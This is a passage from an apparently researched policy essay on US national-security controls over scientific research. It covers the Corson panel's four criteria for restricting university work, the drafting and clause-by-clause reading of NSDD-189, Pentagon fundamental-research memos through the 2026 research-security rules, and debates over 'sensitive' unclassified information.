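Plans for a national computer network failed for similar reasons. In the late 1950s Anatoly Kitov, a military computing specialist, proposed one of the first. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the authorities rejected it, expelled Kitov from the Communist Party and discharged him from the army. Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute in Kiev, then proposed a system called OGAS to collect economic information and manage the whole economy. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, dates the debate over OGAS to 1962–1970 and says officials partly rejected the plan.

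TheArticle identifies the ministries as the main opponents. Gerovitch likewise followed the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies", according to an abstract reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*. The ministries may well have wanted to keep information to themselves, since a shared network would have let planners see more of what each one was doing. But this would be bureaucratic self-protection, and they could have resisted just as hard if none of the data had been secret.

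The design of OGAS had problems of its own. A Times Higher Education review of Benjamin Peters's history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation*, described OGAS as complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks being developed in the West. Levin recalled that Ryad centers could not support many interactive terminals until 1985–1987, when personal computers were arriving.

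### Other explanations, and the Soviet successes

Planning and incentives probably did more than secrecy to make Soviet weapons designers cautious. Alexander's explanation of this caution depends little on secrecy. Suppliers were unreliable, so a designer who asked for a new component might never get it, but the military customer could still insist on delivery of the weapon. The safest course was to reuse parts that already worked. American specialists who examined the SA-6 antiaircraft missile found the same components in several other Soviet missiles, deployed over more than ten years.

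Ideology mattered earlier, around 1950, when the Soviet press attacked American talk of "thinking machines" and party officials denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Gerovitch argues that computer specialists protected themselves by presenting the computer as a tool for mathematical physics, which kept them from using it to model biology and society. The field lost several years of ideas as a result. Ideology does little to explain the choice of 1967, since by 1961 a group of Soviet scientists could publish a collection called "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism", as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

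The embargo mainly kept Soviet engineers from working with the machines they were copying. In 1970 Ryad's managers had to send programmers to East Germany to use an IBM computer. Their own institute did not get a secondhand System/360 running until 1971, years after the manuals had become available.

The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles under some of its tightest secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that secrecy ruins science. These programs had money, first claim on materials and the direct attention of the leadership. Their scientists may also have been freer than other Soviet scientists. Gerovitch cites the historian David Holloway, who called closed defense laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy" where colleagues could exchange ideas. The historian Loren Graham thought funding mattered more than freedom. But money and priority were not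 always enough, since the Tu-144 supersonic airliner had both and still failed.

Soviet work in theoretical fields, including much of mathematics, was often as good as the West's. Theorists need little equipment, so shortages hurt them less than they hurt experimenters, who often had to build their own instruments. This pattern fits the supply explanation well. Secrecy may also have contributed by keeping experimenters out of one another's laboratories, but the Soviet record is not enough to separate the two effects.

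### Using the comparison in American policy

An American official could not use this evidence to estimate how much harm classification would do, because Soviet secrecy was combined with central planning, political policing and chronic shortages, and it covered almost all government business. The United States was deciding whether to extend controls from a small share of research to a somewhat larger one. That step could do far less harm per project than the Soviet system did, but the harm could still be large if the new controls reached fields in which American researchers depended on wide and informal exchange, as they did in openly funded computing.

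The Soviet case is more useful for designing a secret program. If Holloway is right, most of the harm comes from barriers between scientists inside the program, and a government can let them talk to one another while still keeping outsiders out. Outside reviewers with security clearances could catch some of the weak work that Alexander's sources complained about. Someone also has to know enough about the secret results to notice a civilian use for them and ask for their release.

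From Eisenhower to Carter, American orders on classification said that a reference to a classified document was not itself classified if it revealed nothing secret. This prevented the Soviet problem of secret lists of secret lists. Reagan's 1982 order dropped the wording, although Harrison could not tell what difference this made in practice. Low paperwork costs can hide other losses. Harrison notes that the commission on the September 11 attacks criticized American intelligence agencies for sharing too little, and the 3.1 percent figure does not include such losses.

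The history of the System/360 also partly supports the case for controls. IBM's published manuals helped a rival state build compatible machines, even under an embargo. But IBM published the manuals because customers needed them to use the computers, so keeping them from Soviet readers would have meant restricting a product sold around the world. The Soviet Union also needed chips, disk drives and practical experience, which the manuals could not supply.

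To measure the harm secrecy did in the United States, an official would need to compare work the government restricted with similar work it left open, such as inventions with and without patent secrecy orders.

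## Sorting research into open, restricted and classified

The Corson panel could not quantify what the country was losing through open research or the harm that more secrecy would do. Officials still had to decide which projects to restrict, so the panel gave them a procedure for sorting university research. Anyone who wanted a restriction had to justify it, and the panel expected the vast majority of projects to stay open.

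The National Academies report presents the rules as separate recommendations, but an official could follow them in order:

1. Check the research against four criteria. If it fails any of them, leave it unrestricted, whether it is basic or applied.
2. If it meets all four, the government supports it, and it will demonstrably yield military products soon, consider classifying it. The university can then refuse the work.
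3. If it meets all four but does not warrant classification, treat it as a gray area and write limited restrictions into the research contract.

### The four criteria

Officials could restrict research only if it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

- The technology is changing fast, and basic results find applications quickly.
- It has a direct military use that officials can identify, or it is dual-use and the research concerns production techniques.
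- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage soon after obtaining it.
- Nobody else could supply the information, except friendly countries whose controls are as secure as the American ones.

How fast a field is advancing matters because a restriction mostly just delays other countries. The panel thought that leaks were inevitable and that other countries would eventually make the same discoveries. A delay of a few years matters much less in a mature field, and the panel gave the example of the science behind aerodynamic design, which had obvious military importance but was advancing slowly. Most basic research also fails this test, because its applications may be 10 to 20 years away and in unexpected fields. Officials would have to restrict wide areas of science to catch the few results that mattered.

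Under the second criterion, dual-use research counts only if it concerns production. The panel reasoned that scientific concepts had little practical use without the manufacturing know-how that Bucy's task force had wanted to guard.

The third criterion limits restrictions to research that could strengthen Soviet forces. Research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins made to bind to one chosen target, was moving fast and might soon have practical uses, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Few academic results were likely to meet this criterion because Soviet weapons designers were so cautious.

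The fourth criterion prevents pointless restrictions. American authors wrote only about 37 percent of the articles in the world's leading scientific journals, and 30 percent of those in physics, according to the National Academies panel. Sweden and Switzerland had advanced industries but did not belong to COCOM. If a Swedish laboratory was about to publish the same result, restricting the American version would not keep it secret.

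Research had to meet all four criteria to be restricted, so officials who followed the procedure would knowingly accept some serious losses. A discovery expected to give the Soviet Union a decisive weapon in 15 years would stay open. A discovery expected to give it a weapon the next year would also stay open if a friendly country with loose controls had made the same discovery.

### What an agency could ask for in the gray area

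The panel allowed two kinds of restriction in the gray area. Under one, an agency could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded, but not from entering the building or taking classes. This was meant to protect know-how, which a visitor could not pick up from a casual look at the equipment.

Corson discussed the awkward case of a similar laboratory next door that had no federal funding. If visitors tried to join it for an extended period, in violation of their visas, the university could properly tell the government about it when asked. The panel did not want universities to monitor foreigners, and it recognized that some would object even to answering such requests.

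The other restriction was prepublication review. Researchers would send specified manuscripts to the agency's contract officer and the publisher at the same time, and the officer would have 60 days to ask for changes. The officer could not require changes, and the university would keep the right to publish. Corson acknowledged that the government would still be a powerful negotiator, since it could cancel the contract or classify the research.

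A Defense Science Board task force had proposed a stricter system in January 1982. According to the National Academies panel, a researcher whose paper contained sensitive export-controlled information would have had to change the paper or get a license before publishing, even in an American journal.

The panel advised agencies not to use EAR or ITAR in the gray area. With a contract, researchers knew about possible restrictions before they started and could negotiate the terms. Under the export rules, some had learned only afterward that their results might be covered, and violators risked fines and prison. Contracts also raised fewer constitutional problems, because researchers agreed to the limits in return for funding.

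Contract terms could not restrict research that the government did not fund. The National Academies panel thought this gap was tolerable because companies would keep commercially valuable results to themselves, the government already had contracts for most research of near-term military use, and scientists would cooperate if they knew of a genuine danger. The cryptographers' arrangement with the NSA somewhat supported the last point, although the panel doubted that most other fields could copy it.

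Agencies would also have to record and tabulate their gray-area restrictions regularly. The panel had wanted to know how often officials disallowed exchange visits, applied export rules to research results, or classified findings from projects that had unexpectedly become sensitive. Agencies had not kept adequate data, so nobody could tell whether the gray area was growing. No agency had a mission that encouraged it to measure the drawbacks of control.

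### The critical technologies list

The Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, which Congress had ordered in 1979, had reached about 700 pages. Its compilers had broken weapons systems down and listed what went into them. Corson thought they had done an excellent job, but advanced weapons depend on much ordinary industrial technology. A recent draft included methods for mass-producing microwave tubes and magnet materials such as samarium cobalt, which manufacturers in several parts of the world used routinely. Applied literally, the list would have brought much basic research under export controls.

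Because the list was classified, scientists risked heavy fines under rules based partly on a document they were not allowed to see.

The panel recommended drastic cuts that would remove technologies unlikely to improve Soviet defenses significantly in the near term, science underlying mature technologies, science underlying dual-use technologies that did not concern production, and harmless components of sensitive devices. These tests resemble the first three university criteria. The panel included no test for whether other countries had the technology, although its main complaint about the microwave tubes and magnets was that other countries had them. The tube-making methods might have survived the cuts, unless officials judged them mature.

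Corson's general advice was to build "high walls around narrow areas", though he had little hope of seeing a suitable list soon.

### Two examples from microelectronics

In a hypothetical 1982 case, the Pentagon pays a university group to develop a new step in manufacturing integrated circuits. The case closely follows an example of a gray area in the National Academies panel's summary, in which campus research merges into process technology with possible military uses.

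The project easily meets the first two criteria, since chips were improving quickly and the work concerns production. The third is more debatable. Soviet engineers already had Western chipmaking machines, so they could quickly use a better technique. But according to a CIA table that Corson reprinted, the equipment and processes the Soviets had acquired could, if combined, meet all their military requirements in microelectronics. If so, one more technique might add little.

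The fourth criterion is even harder to apply, because Japanese companies also made advanced chips. Japan belonged to COCOM, whose members enforced their controls unevenly, so an official would have to judge whether Japan's controls were as secure as America's.

If the official decided that they were, and that the Soviet gain would be significant, the project would fall in the gray area. The contract could keep a Soviet visitor off the project, but the visitor could still take the professor's course on semiconductors. The group would send its papers to the contract officer and the journal at the same time. If the group were instead designing a chip for a particular missile, the agency should consider classification.

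Suppose a colleague writes a theoretical paper on how electrons move through very thin layers of silicon. The paper describes no direct military use or production technique, so it fails the second criterion, which is enough to leave it open. It would probably fail others too, since theorists abroad could work out the same result and engineers might need years to use it. The author could show a draft to a Soviet student without asking anyone. But if the author added an appendix with the temperatures and timings for growing the layers, the paper would describe part of a production technique, and the official would have to check it again.

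Real papers were harder to sort because authors and officials disagreed about what was in them. Hajime Sakai, the University of Massachusetts physicist whose two papers officials blocked at San Diego, told Ackland and Atlas that everything in the papers came from the open literature or the group's experiment. If so, the material from the literature would not have met the fourth criterion, and officials would have needed to examine only the experimental results.

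### Security by accomplishment

The panel defended its preference for openness with a strategy it called "security by accomplishment". The United States would stay ahead by developing new technology faster than its adversaries, and would accept that they could read its papers. Open publication exposes errors and duplicated work, and lets scientists borrow methods from other fields. The panel also believed that American industry absorbed new technology better than Soviet industry did, so the United States would gain more from a paper that both countries read. Like the five university presidents, the panel feared that restrictions would drive the best researchers out of the fields most useful to the military.

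The panel's main historical example was the transistor. The panel credited the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s with stimulating the electronics and computer industries and giving the United States a great lead in both. The example is suggestive, but the panel did not compare the transistor with a similar technology that the government had kept secret.

The Pentagon's VHSIC chip program gives more direct evidence of the harm restrictions can do. Major universities declined to join the $225 million program because of its limits on foreigners and publication, according to an Academy study cited by Ackland and Atlas. These limits were broader than those the panel proposed. Physics Today reported that the program office preferred US citizens even for basic research, whereas the panel would have excluded only nationals of designated countries, and only from gray-area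 projects.

The argument depends heavily on how fast each side could turn research into weapons. In a footnote, the panel mentioned a claim it had not been able to explore, that the Soviet Union might introduce new technology sooner because it redesigned its weapons more often. If so, the Soviet Union could sometimes have been the first to use an American discovery in a weapon. Intelligence officials thought the American lead had shrunk in some areas because the Soviets had absorbed Western technology, but as far as the panel could tell, little of that technology had come from open research.

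A stronger industry offers less protection against an adversary that needs little industry to do harm. Wallerstein (2003), who had been a staff consultant on the report, looked back at it in *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"*. He thought the panel had been right about openness on campuses, and that the government could restrict substantially fewer fields after the Cold War. But he worried that a few trained people with modest equipment could make biological weapons. He therefore advised scientists not to publish laboratory "recipes" in fields such as biotechnology, and accepted a modest delay for security review of some papers.

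Harold Shapiro, a panel member and president of the University of Michigan, endorsed all the recommendations in the National Academies report but added a comment. He noted that the panel had taken American defense policy as given, including its general attitude toward classification.

### Objections from officials and universities

An official applying the criteria had to forecast how soon a result would have a use and what the Soviet military would do with it. The panel did not say how many years "near-term" meant or how large a "significant" advantage had to be, and it admitted that nobody could specify the gray area precisely. The intelligence agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet work in a particular field. The panel observed that the safe course for an official in doubt was to refuse.

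Much of this judgment would fall to contract officers. Leo Young, the Pentagon's director of research and laboratory management, called the criteria "excellent conceptually but impractical" because they left these officers too much discretion, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy—maybe* (July 1984). Corson similarly worried that the official who chose a project might leave the contract to someone at another office, who would add restrictions to stay out of trouble. The only remedies Corson could suggest were clear policy from the top and better training.

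Officials who wanted tighter controls could object that the panel's terms were too weak. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told Ackland and Atlas that the Pentagon's intervention at San Diego had averted "a significant security disaster". Under the panel's rules, the Pentagon could have requested changes but not required them unless it classified the work. Journals might also send a manuscript to foreign referees before the 60 days were up. A bar based on nationality could also miss some of the people it was meant to stop. According to the National Academies panel, Soviet intelligence questioned students from Third World countries and may have recruited some.

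Universities objected that nationality bars were discriminatory, as the five presidents had in the 1981 letter that the National Academies reprinted. The panel's version was much narrower, but it would still exclude people for their citizenship rather than their conduct. Graduate students learn research by working on their professors' projects, so a student who could attend classes but not join the project would miss an important part of their training.

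Some supporters of openness saw the gray area as a concession. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind Closed Doors* (1982), a student editorial, argued that the panel had conceded more than many scientists normally would, in the hope of preventing harsher limits.

The Pentagon soon proposed harsher limits anyway. A plan it put to universities in March 1984 would have required researchers to submit papers on "sensitive" basic research to the Pentagon 60 days before sending them to a journal. For sensitive applied research, the period would have been 90 days, and the Pentagon could have blocked publication. It also wanted to bar foreign nationals from sensitive projects. The Pentagon said that less than 1 percent of the basic research it funded was sensitive, but the presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT replied that their universities could not accept contracts that required government approval to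 publish.

Restrictions were also spreading in other ways. In 1983 and 1984, two universities held short courses on composite materials that admitted only US citizens, according to a list of closed meetings and courses that the National Academies printed. The Corson panel had opposed any limit on classroom enrollment, even in gray areas. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 more scientific papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*.

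By then Corson had begun to doubt the idea. He told a House hearing in May 1984 that agencies were extending "grayness" to more fields, and that the concept might prove unworkable if this continued. The government would then have to choose between completely open and classified research, as it did in the 1985 directive. Corson expected science to prosper if the gray areas stayed open, but warned that officials who still worried about leaks would probably return to export rules.

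## Writing the rule that exempts fundamental research

The White House began work on a rule less than three months after the Corson report came out, at first looking for a way to restrict research. On December 23, 1982, President Reagan signed National Security Study Directive 14-82, which ordered a group of agencies to draft a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. By the time NSDD-189 followed almost three years later, officials had given up on a sensitive category for fundamental research and settled on classification as the way to control it.

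### Arguments in the White House and the Pentagon

The agencies had to work out how to identify sensitive research, whether contract terms could replace the other controls on federally funded work, and whether the State Department should use visas more often to keep technology from leaking. They also had to weigh any restriction against the harm of slowing science. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the group, which had until March 1, 1983, to report. Its members met up to three times a week, often for seven or eight hours, and wrote seven drafts without fully agreeing on any, according to Physics Today (1983). The group broke up in late February. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, then used a classified directive to start a broader study that also covered research the government did not fund.

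Universities would probably have accepted the gray area at this point. In April 1983 the DOD-University Forum, where university presidents met Pentagon officials, endorsed a report that recommended following the Corson panel's principles and writing any controls into research contracts. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, later called the panel's plan "a workable middle ground". But university presidents rejected the Pentagon's plan of March 1984, which would have allowed it to block some papers.

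That proposal came out of a review under Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy, who wanted tighter controls on technology. Perle's main opponent was Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering. DeLauer thought "sensitive" was too vague for contract officers, who might apply it to far more research than anyone intended. He called the idea of restricting unclassified research "crazy". DeLauer's own deputy, Edith Martin, defended the category against him at a forum meeting that April.

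A month later, on May 24, Martin surprised a House hearing by reading out a new policy that made classification the only control. According to Physics Today, the main person behind the policy was George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, who had decided that the Pentagon should "fish or cut bait".

The universities got a simpler rule than the one they had endorsed, largely because DeLauer thought the compromise was unworkable. The new rule was not obviously safer for them, because an official who worried about a project and could no longer call it sensitive might classify it instead. Gray said it was too early to tell whether this would happen. Corson predicted at the same hearing that major research universities would abandon any field in which the government imposed classification.

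DeLauer and Perle then argued "for the better part of a year" over the wording of a presidential directive, according to Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy* (1985). The final text included three phrases that were not in Martin's statement: "to the maximum extent possible", "where the national security requires control", and "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". It also defined fundamental research, which Martin had not.

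On September 17, 1985, at a news conference about Soviet efforts to collect American technology, Perle said that significant restrictions on unclassified material "would impair our own scientific and technical efforts". Reagan signed NSDD-189 four days later.

### Reading the directive clause by clause

NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is about a page long. Most of its force is in one paragraph of policy, which depends on the definition before it.

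Basic or applied research counts as fundamental if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly". The danger of a particular result is not directly part of the test. A laser study with an obvious military use would count if physicists ordinarily publish such studies. In a 1985 Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, IBM's chief scientist, Lewis Branscomb, pointed out that the policy in principle protects open research in company and national laboratories as well as on campuses.

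The phrase "to the maximum extent possible" qualifies the general promise that the products of fundamental research will remain unrestricted. It sets no standard for what is possible and leaves that judgment to the agencies. The paragraph's last sentence is much firmer because it forbids any restriction on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, with one exception. An agency that wanted to restrict such a project would therefore have to rely on the exception and could not just argue that openness was impossible.

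Under the rule, an agency must classify research where national security "requires control", but the rule includes no test for when that is. Officials had to use the general rules on classification, which Reagan had tightened in 1982. President Carter's order had told officials in reasonable doubt to choose the less restrictive option. Under Reagan's order, they had to protect the information until someone settled the question. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president, complained that this reversed the presumption in favor of openness. A White House official replied that there was no evidence of the overclassification that critics feared.

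Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract. A university that does no secret research can then turn the project down, as COGR has noted, instead of having to abandon an experiment partway through.

Agencies must also periodically review their grants and contracts for "potential classification", which reduces the certainty that the previous clause provides. A project can start open and become secret after students have based their theses on it. Shattuck thought Reagan's 1982 order already let officials classify research at any stage.

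The directive bans other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Robert McFarlane, who had succeeded Clark as national security adviser, highlighted this exception in a covering memorandum, reminding agencies that they could still control unclassified information under laws written expressly for that purpose. Physics Today listed four such laws: the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act, and the two statutes behind ITAR and EAR. The directive therefore left the export rules in force on campuses. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the clause a loophole and noted that McFarlane had not asked agencies to use these powers with caution. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) reported that the administration would keep tightening export controls.

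The exception's importance depended on the export regulations. Branscomb thought it "bears watching" and turned to the Commerce Department's redrafting of its rules on research. Those rules eventually included their own exemption.

NSDD-189 is a presidential directive to federal agencies, not a law, so it cannot override an act of Congress, and a later president can replace it. It also covers only federally funded research, so it neither protects research that a company pays for itself nor gives the government new power to classify the results.

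### How closely it followed the Corson report

Harold Relyea, a specialist on government secrecy at the Congressional Research Service, judged in the book *Silencing Science* that the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' obituary for Corson. The two documents mostly support his view, though not all the differences between them favor secrecy.

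The directive cites the panel's finding that universities and open communication were a minor source of losses. It also warns that a "more significant problem may well develop" as universities worked more closely with industry. Deutch and colleagues had raised a similar concern in the report. Like the panel, the drafters wanted researchers to learn about restrictions before they started work.

The directive omits the panel's four criteria, so officials do not have to show that an adversary would gain much from the research or lacks another source for it. The directive also preserves the export laws, which the panel wanted kept out of the gray area, and does not require agencies to record their restrictions.

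The directive is more open than the report on gray-area research. The panel would have allowed limited contract restrictions on the hypothetical chip-manufacturing project of 1982. NSDD-189 requires the Pentagon to classify the project, find a statute that covers it, or leave it unrestricted. Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) called the result "an uneasy truce". Whether universities gained from this trade depends on how often agencies classified research or invoked a statute, which is hard to establish because records are lacking.

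### Applying the rule to a grant and a contract

A contract officer cannot easily tell what physicists "ordinarily" publish. In February 1986 the Department of Defense therefore proposed a more mechanical test, based on which budget pays for the work and who does it, according to *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, an article in the materials science journal MRS Bulletin. The department has kept that test. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, restated it in *Fundamental Research* (2010), usually called the Carter memo.

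The Pentagon sorts its research money into numbered budget activities. Under the memo, basic research (activity 1, formerly "6.1") counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Applied research (activity 2, formerly "6.2") counts as fundamental if a university does it on campus. The exception is applied research that is very likely to disclose how military systems perform, or manufacturing technologies "unique and critical to defense", if the parties have written restrictions into the contract.

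This exception brings back something close to the gray area. It covers manufacturing methods and military applications, the panel's main concerns, and works through contract terms. Because the Pentagon treats the work as no longer fundamental, it can restrict it without classifying it or coming into direct conflict with NSDD-189. Carter wanted such cases to be "rare and exceptional" and ordered the heads of the military departments and agencies to review them personally.

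Carter's memo largely repeated the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell why a second memo was needed. Carter added rules on subcontracts and wrote of "residual issues", which may mean that officials were still imposing restrictions the first memo had ruled out. In August 2025 the Pentagon released new guidance with the same presumptions and a decision tool for program managers. According to COGR, it also advised against extending security reviews to students or junior staff unless a specific requirement applied.

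Suppose the Air Force wants to fund an applied study of ceramic coatings that resist heat, and a university laboratory would do the work on campus with a grant from activity 2. The program manager would go through these steps:

1. Decide, before the award, whether the work needs classification. General research on coatings probably does not. If it did, the university could decline the grant.
2. Check the budget and the place. Applied research on campus is presumed to be fundamental.
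3. Check the exception. If the study is unlikely to disclose a weapon's performance or a critical manufacturing technology, the presumption stands.
4. State in the call for proposals and in the grant that the research is fundamental. The laboratory can then publish without approval, and the Air Force should not restrict the involvement of foreign researchers.
5. Keep monitoring the work. If the laboratory starts fitting its coatings to a particular missile, the manager has to go back to the first step.

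Suppose a manufacturer wins a contract for the same study, with money from the same budget activity. Applied research at a company is not presumed to be fundamental, so the Air Force can require approval of publications, and the usual export rules apply. The manufacturer would probably want to keep the recipe secret anyway. If it hires the university laboratory to do part of the study, that part can still be fundamental, as long as the company and the laboratory define it that way and the contracting agency certifies it. The company's restrictions then do not apply to the laboratory.

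The same experiment can therefore be open or restricted depending on who does it, which makes the rule quick to apply but a rough guide to risk. The test also fits companies poorly. If the manufacturer did basic research with activity 1 money but ordinarily kept such results to itself, Carter's memo would still count the work as fundamental, while the definition in NSDD-189 would make it proprietary.

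### From restricting results to restricting collaborators

NSDD-189 is still in force, but since 2021 the government has increasingly controlled whom federally funded scientists work with, while leaving their results open. In the last week of his first term, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) to protect federally funded research from misappropriation by foreign governments. The Biden administration kept it and told agencies to collect more information from universities and require them to run research security programs, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an overview by the law firm Mayer Brown. In 2023 the Pentagon began to require a security review of every fundamental research project it selected for funding, as described in Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy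 Imposes Security Reviews for Universities*.

The rules became much stricter in 2026. Congress had barred the Pentagon from using that fiscal year's money to fund university research with institutions on its "1286 list", which names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to the research it funds. In January the Pentagon cut off research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. It also ordered annual spot checks of all fundamental research awards that already carried security conditions and at least 25 percent of the rest, according to *The Week of Jan 12, 2026*, in the American Institute of Physics newsletter FYI.

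A new decision matrix followed on March 9. It requires officials to check 13 federal lists, up from four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), but they now look back five years instead of ten. Under the matrix, the Department of War (2026) will not fund a university to do fundamental research with an organization on any of the lists, or with equipment from such an organization.

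The coatings grant would now need another check. If the proposal named a partner at a listed Chinese university, the Air Force could not fund it without a waiver. If the professor had only written a paper with someone there in the past five years, the Air Force would have to require measures to reduce the risk but could not reject the proposal for that reason alone. A Chinese graduate student could still work in the laboratory, because the matrix bars organizations and their employees and does not exclude people by nationality. The laboratory could also publish all its findings, which engineers at the listed university could read.

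These rules are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which protects the "conduct" of research as well as its reporting. In his memo, Carter took this to include the involvement of foreign researchers. The ban on working with institutions on the 1286 list rests on an act of Congress, so it fits the exception for statutes. The matrix's extension of the ban to the other 12 lists looks harder to defend because it rests only on department memorandums. Officials could reply that they are only choosing what to fund, but NSDD-189 is entirely about government-funded research, so this reply would leave the directive with little effect.

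### The case for the new rules and the universities' reply

The best argument for restricting collaborators is that a ban on certain partners can protect know-how while leaving the literature open, so American scientists lose less than they would under secrecy. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee behind *Fox in the Henhouse*, called it "a commonsense policy" that the Pentagon should not pay for research with Chinese military entities. *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, a National Defense University essay by Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), describes security and innovation as equal foundations of national defense.

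The Corson panel's nationality bar for gray-area projects offers some precedent for the Pentagon's 2026 rules. The 2026 rules are fairer in one respect, because they restrict people based on where they work rather than their citizenship. But the panel meant its bar for very few projects, while the Pentagon's applies to every subject it funds, so a project on pure mathematics would face the same ban as one on missile coatings. A uniform ban is easier to administer, but it doesn't match the restriction to the risk.

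Universities have objected most successfully in Congress. Higher education associations opposed the SAFE Research Act, a bill based on the House committee's findings, and Congress left it out of the defense authorization act for 2026. Lawmakers also dropped an amendment that would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign entities.

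Hogan Lovells called the focus on co-authors "a real challenge" for universities. Modern papers often have many authors in several countries, some of whom contribute very little, so a professor may have to explain a connection to someone they have never met. The department has already asked universities for such explanations and imposed conditions on some relationships. Mayer Brown added that a university that fails to meet any new award term can face a claim for defrauding the government. A cautious university might therefore discourage collaborations that the rules allow.

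The Department of War told 30 universities to audit their academic and financial ties to listed foreign institutions, as well as their research collaborations, and to report their findings by August 31, 2026. The audits went beyond projects the department funded. Because it made future federal research money depend on the audits, the department could put pressure on work that it does not fund and that NSDD-189 does not protect.

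The National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, announced in July that it would bar the use of its funds for research with entities on the government's lists, according to AIP's FYI in *The Week of July 13, 2026*. Lead researchers would also have to give up any appointments with, or research support from, those entities. The foundation said its existing safeguards were "not sufficient" and that matching the Pentagon's rules would reduce paperwork. It planned to apply the policy in the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026. A separate White House proposal on federal grants, which would also restrict international collaboration, drew nearly 300,000 public comments.

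Moolenaar introduced a bill in May that would write similar limits into law for every federal agency. If Congress passed it, the restrictions would fall within NSDD-189's exception for statutes, and the government could enforce them without changing the directive.

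## Deciding whether to restrict unclassified information

NSDD-189 ruled out a "sensitive" category for federally funded fundamental research. A year earlier, officials had begun work on such a category for the government's other unclassified information, such as engineering reports, test data and purchasing records. Their plans soon extended to the databases scientists used to look up published papers.

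### The mosaic argument

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. A supply order, a test schedule and a contractor's report might together show what a new weapon can do. Officials called such a combination a "mosaic" and worried that computer searches had made the pieces much easier to collect.

Government lawyers had already argued in court that public information can become dangerous once someone collects it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *National Security and Scientific Communications* recounts the case. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A journalist had compiled the article entirely from public sources. A federal judge forbade publication. No higher court reviewed the decision, because another journal printed essentially the same information. The case is a weak precedent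 for other fields, since the Atomic Energy Act gives the government unusual power over information about nuclear weapons.

Soviet engineers also appear to have made good use of unclassified documents. In *Controlling Unclassified Scientific and Technical Information*, Walter Blados (1987), who managed technical information for the Air Force, reported that documents from NASA and its contractors had been their most important unclassified source on aerospace. He wrote that these documents covered the space shuttle's airframe, flight computers and propulsion, and saved Soviet industry years of work on a very similar vehicle. This is more specific than anything the Corson panel heard about universities, but it mostly concerns engineering, and Blados did not explain how anyone had calculated the savings.

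Classifying sensitive technical documents would have kept them from Soviet engineers, but also from any American company without cleared staff and secure storage. In 1983, Congress gave the Pentagon a less restrictive way to control them. Until then, the Freedom of Information Act had required the department to give unclassified technical data to anyone who asked, even if sending it abroad required an export license. The new law let the Pentagon withhold data under its control that had a military or space application, required an export license, and disclosed critical technology. American and Canadian companies could still get the data by certifying that they had a legitimate use for it and would obey the export laws. The law did not affect fundamental research.

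The Pentagon was already restricting some university work without classifying it. In 1984 it surveyed more than 123,000 of its research reports, about a fifth of them from universities. It had limited the distribution of 3.5 percent of the university reports and classified 1.3 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Why the category tends to grow

Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so the mosaic argument alone gives a cautious official little reason to leave any fact unrestricted. A workable category of restricted information needs a further test, such as the conditions in the 1983 law. Restricting one fact also achieves little if an adversary can guess it from the others.

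A looser category can also cover more information than classification does. Officials can apply a "sensitive" label much more freely because it requires no finding that release would damage national security, and no safes or clearances. The dispute over government databases soon showed that this could happen quickly.

### NSDD-145 and the Poindexter policy

On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of government computers and networks, with power to approve their standards. According to an NSA memorandum quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from the privacy group EPIC, the agency had "engineered" the directive.

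The directive relied on the mosaic argument that unclassified information could "reveal highly classified and other sensitive information when taken in aggregate". It therefore required agencies to protect sensitive government information in proportion to the threat, but told officials only to encourage, advise and assist the owners of private databases.

Pentagon officials wanted to go further and were considering licensing foreign users and using software to record who searched for phrases such as "phased-array radar", according to *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986). Soviet researchers openly said they reached American databases through networks in Canada and Europe, which was legal. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee carrying out NSDD-145, said he would support a monitor on commercial services like Nexis if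 necessary.

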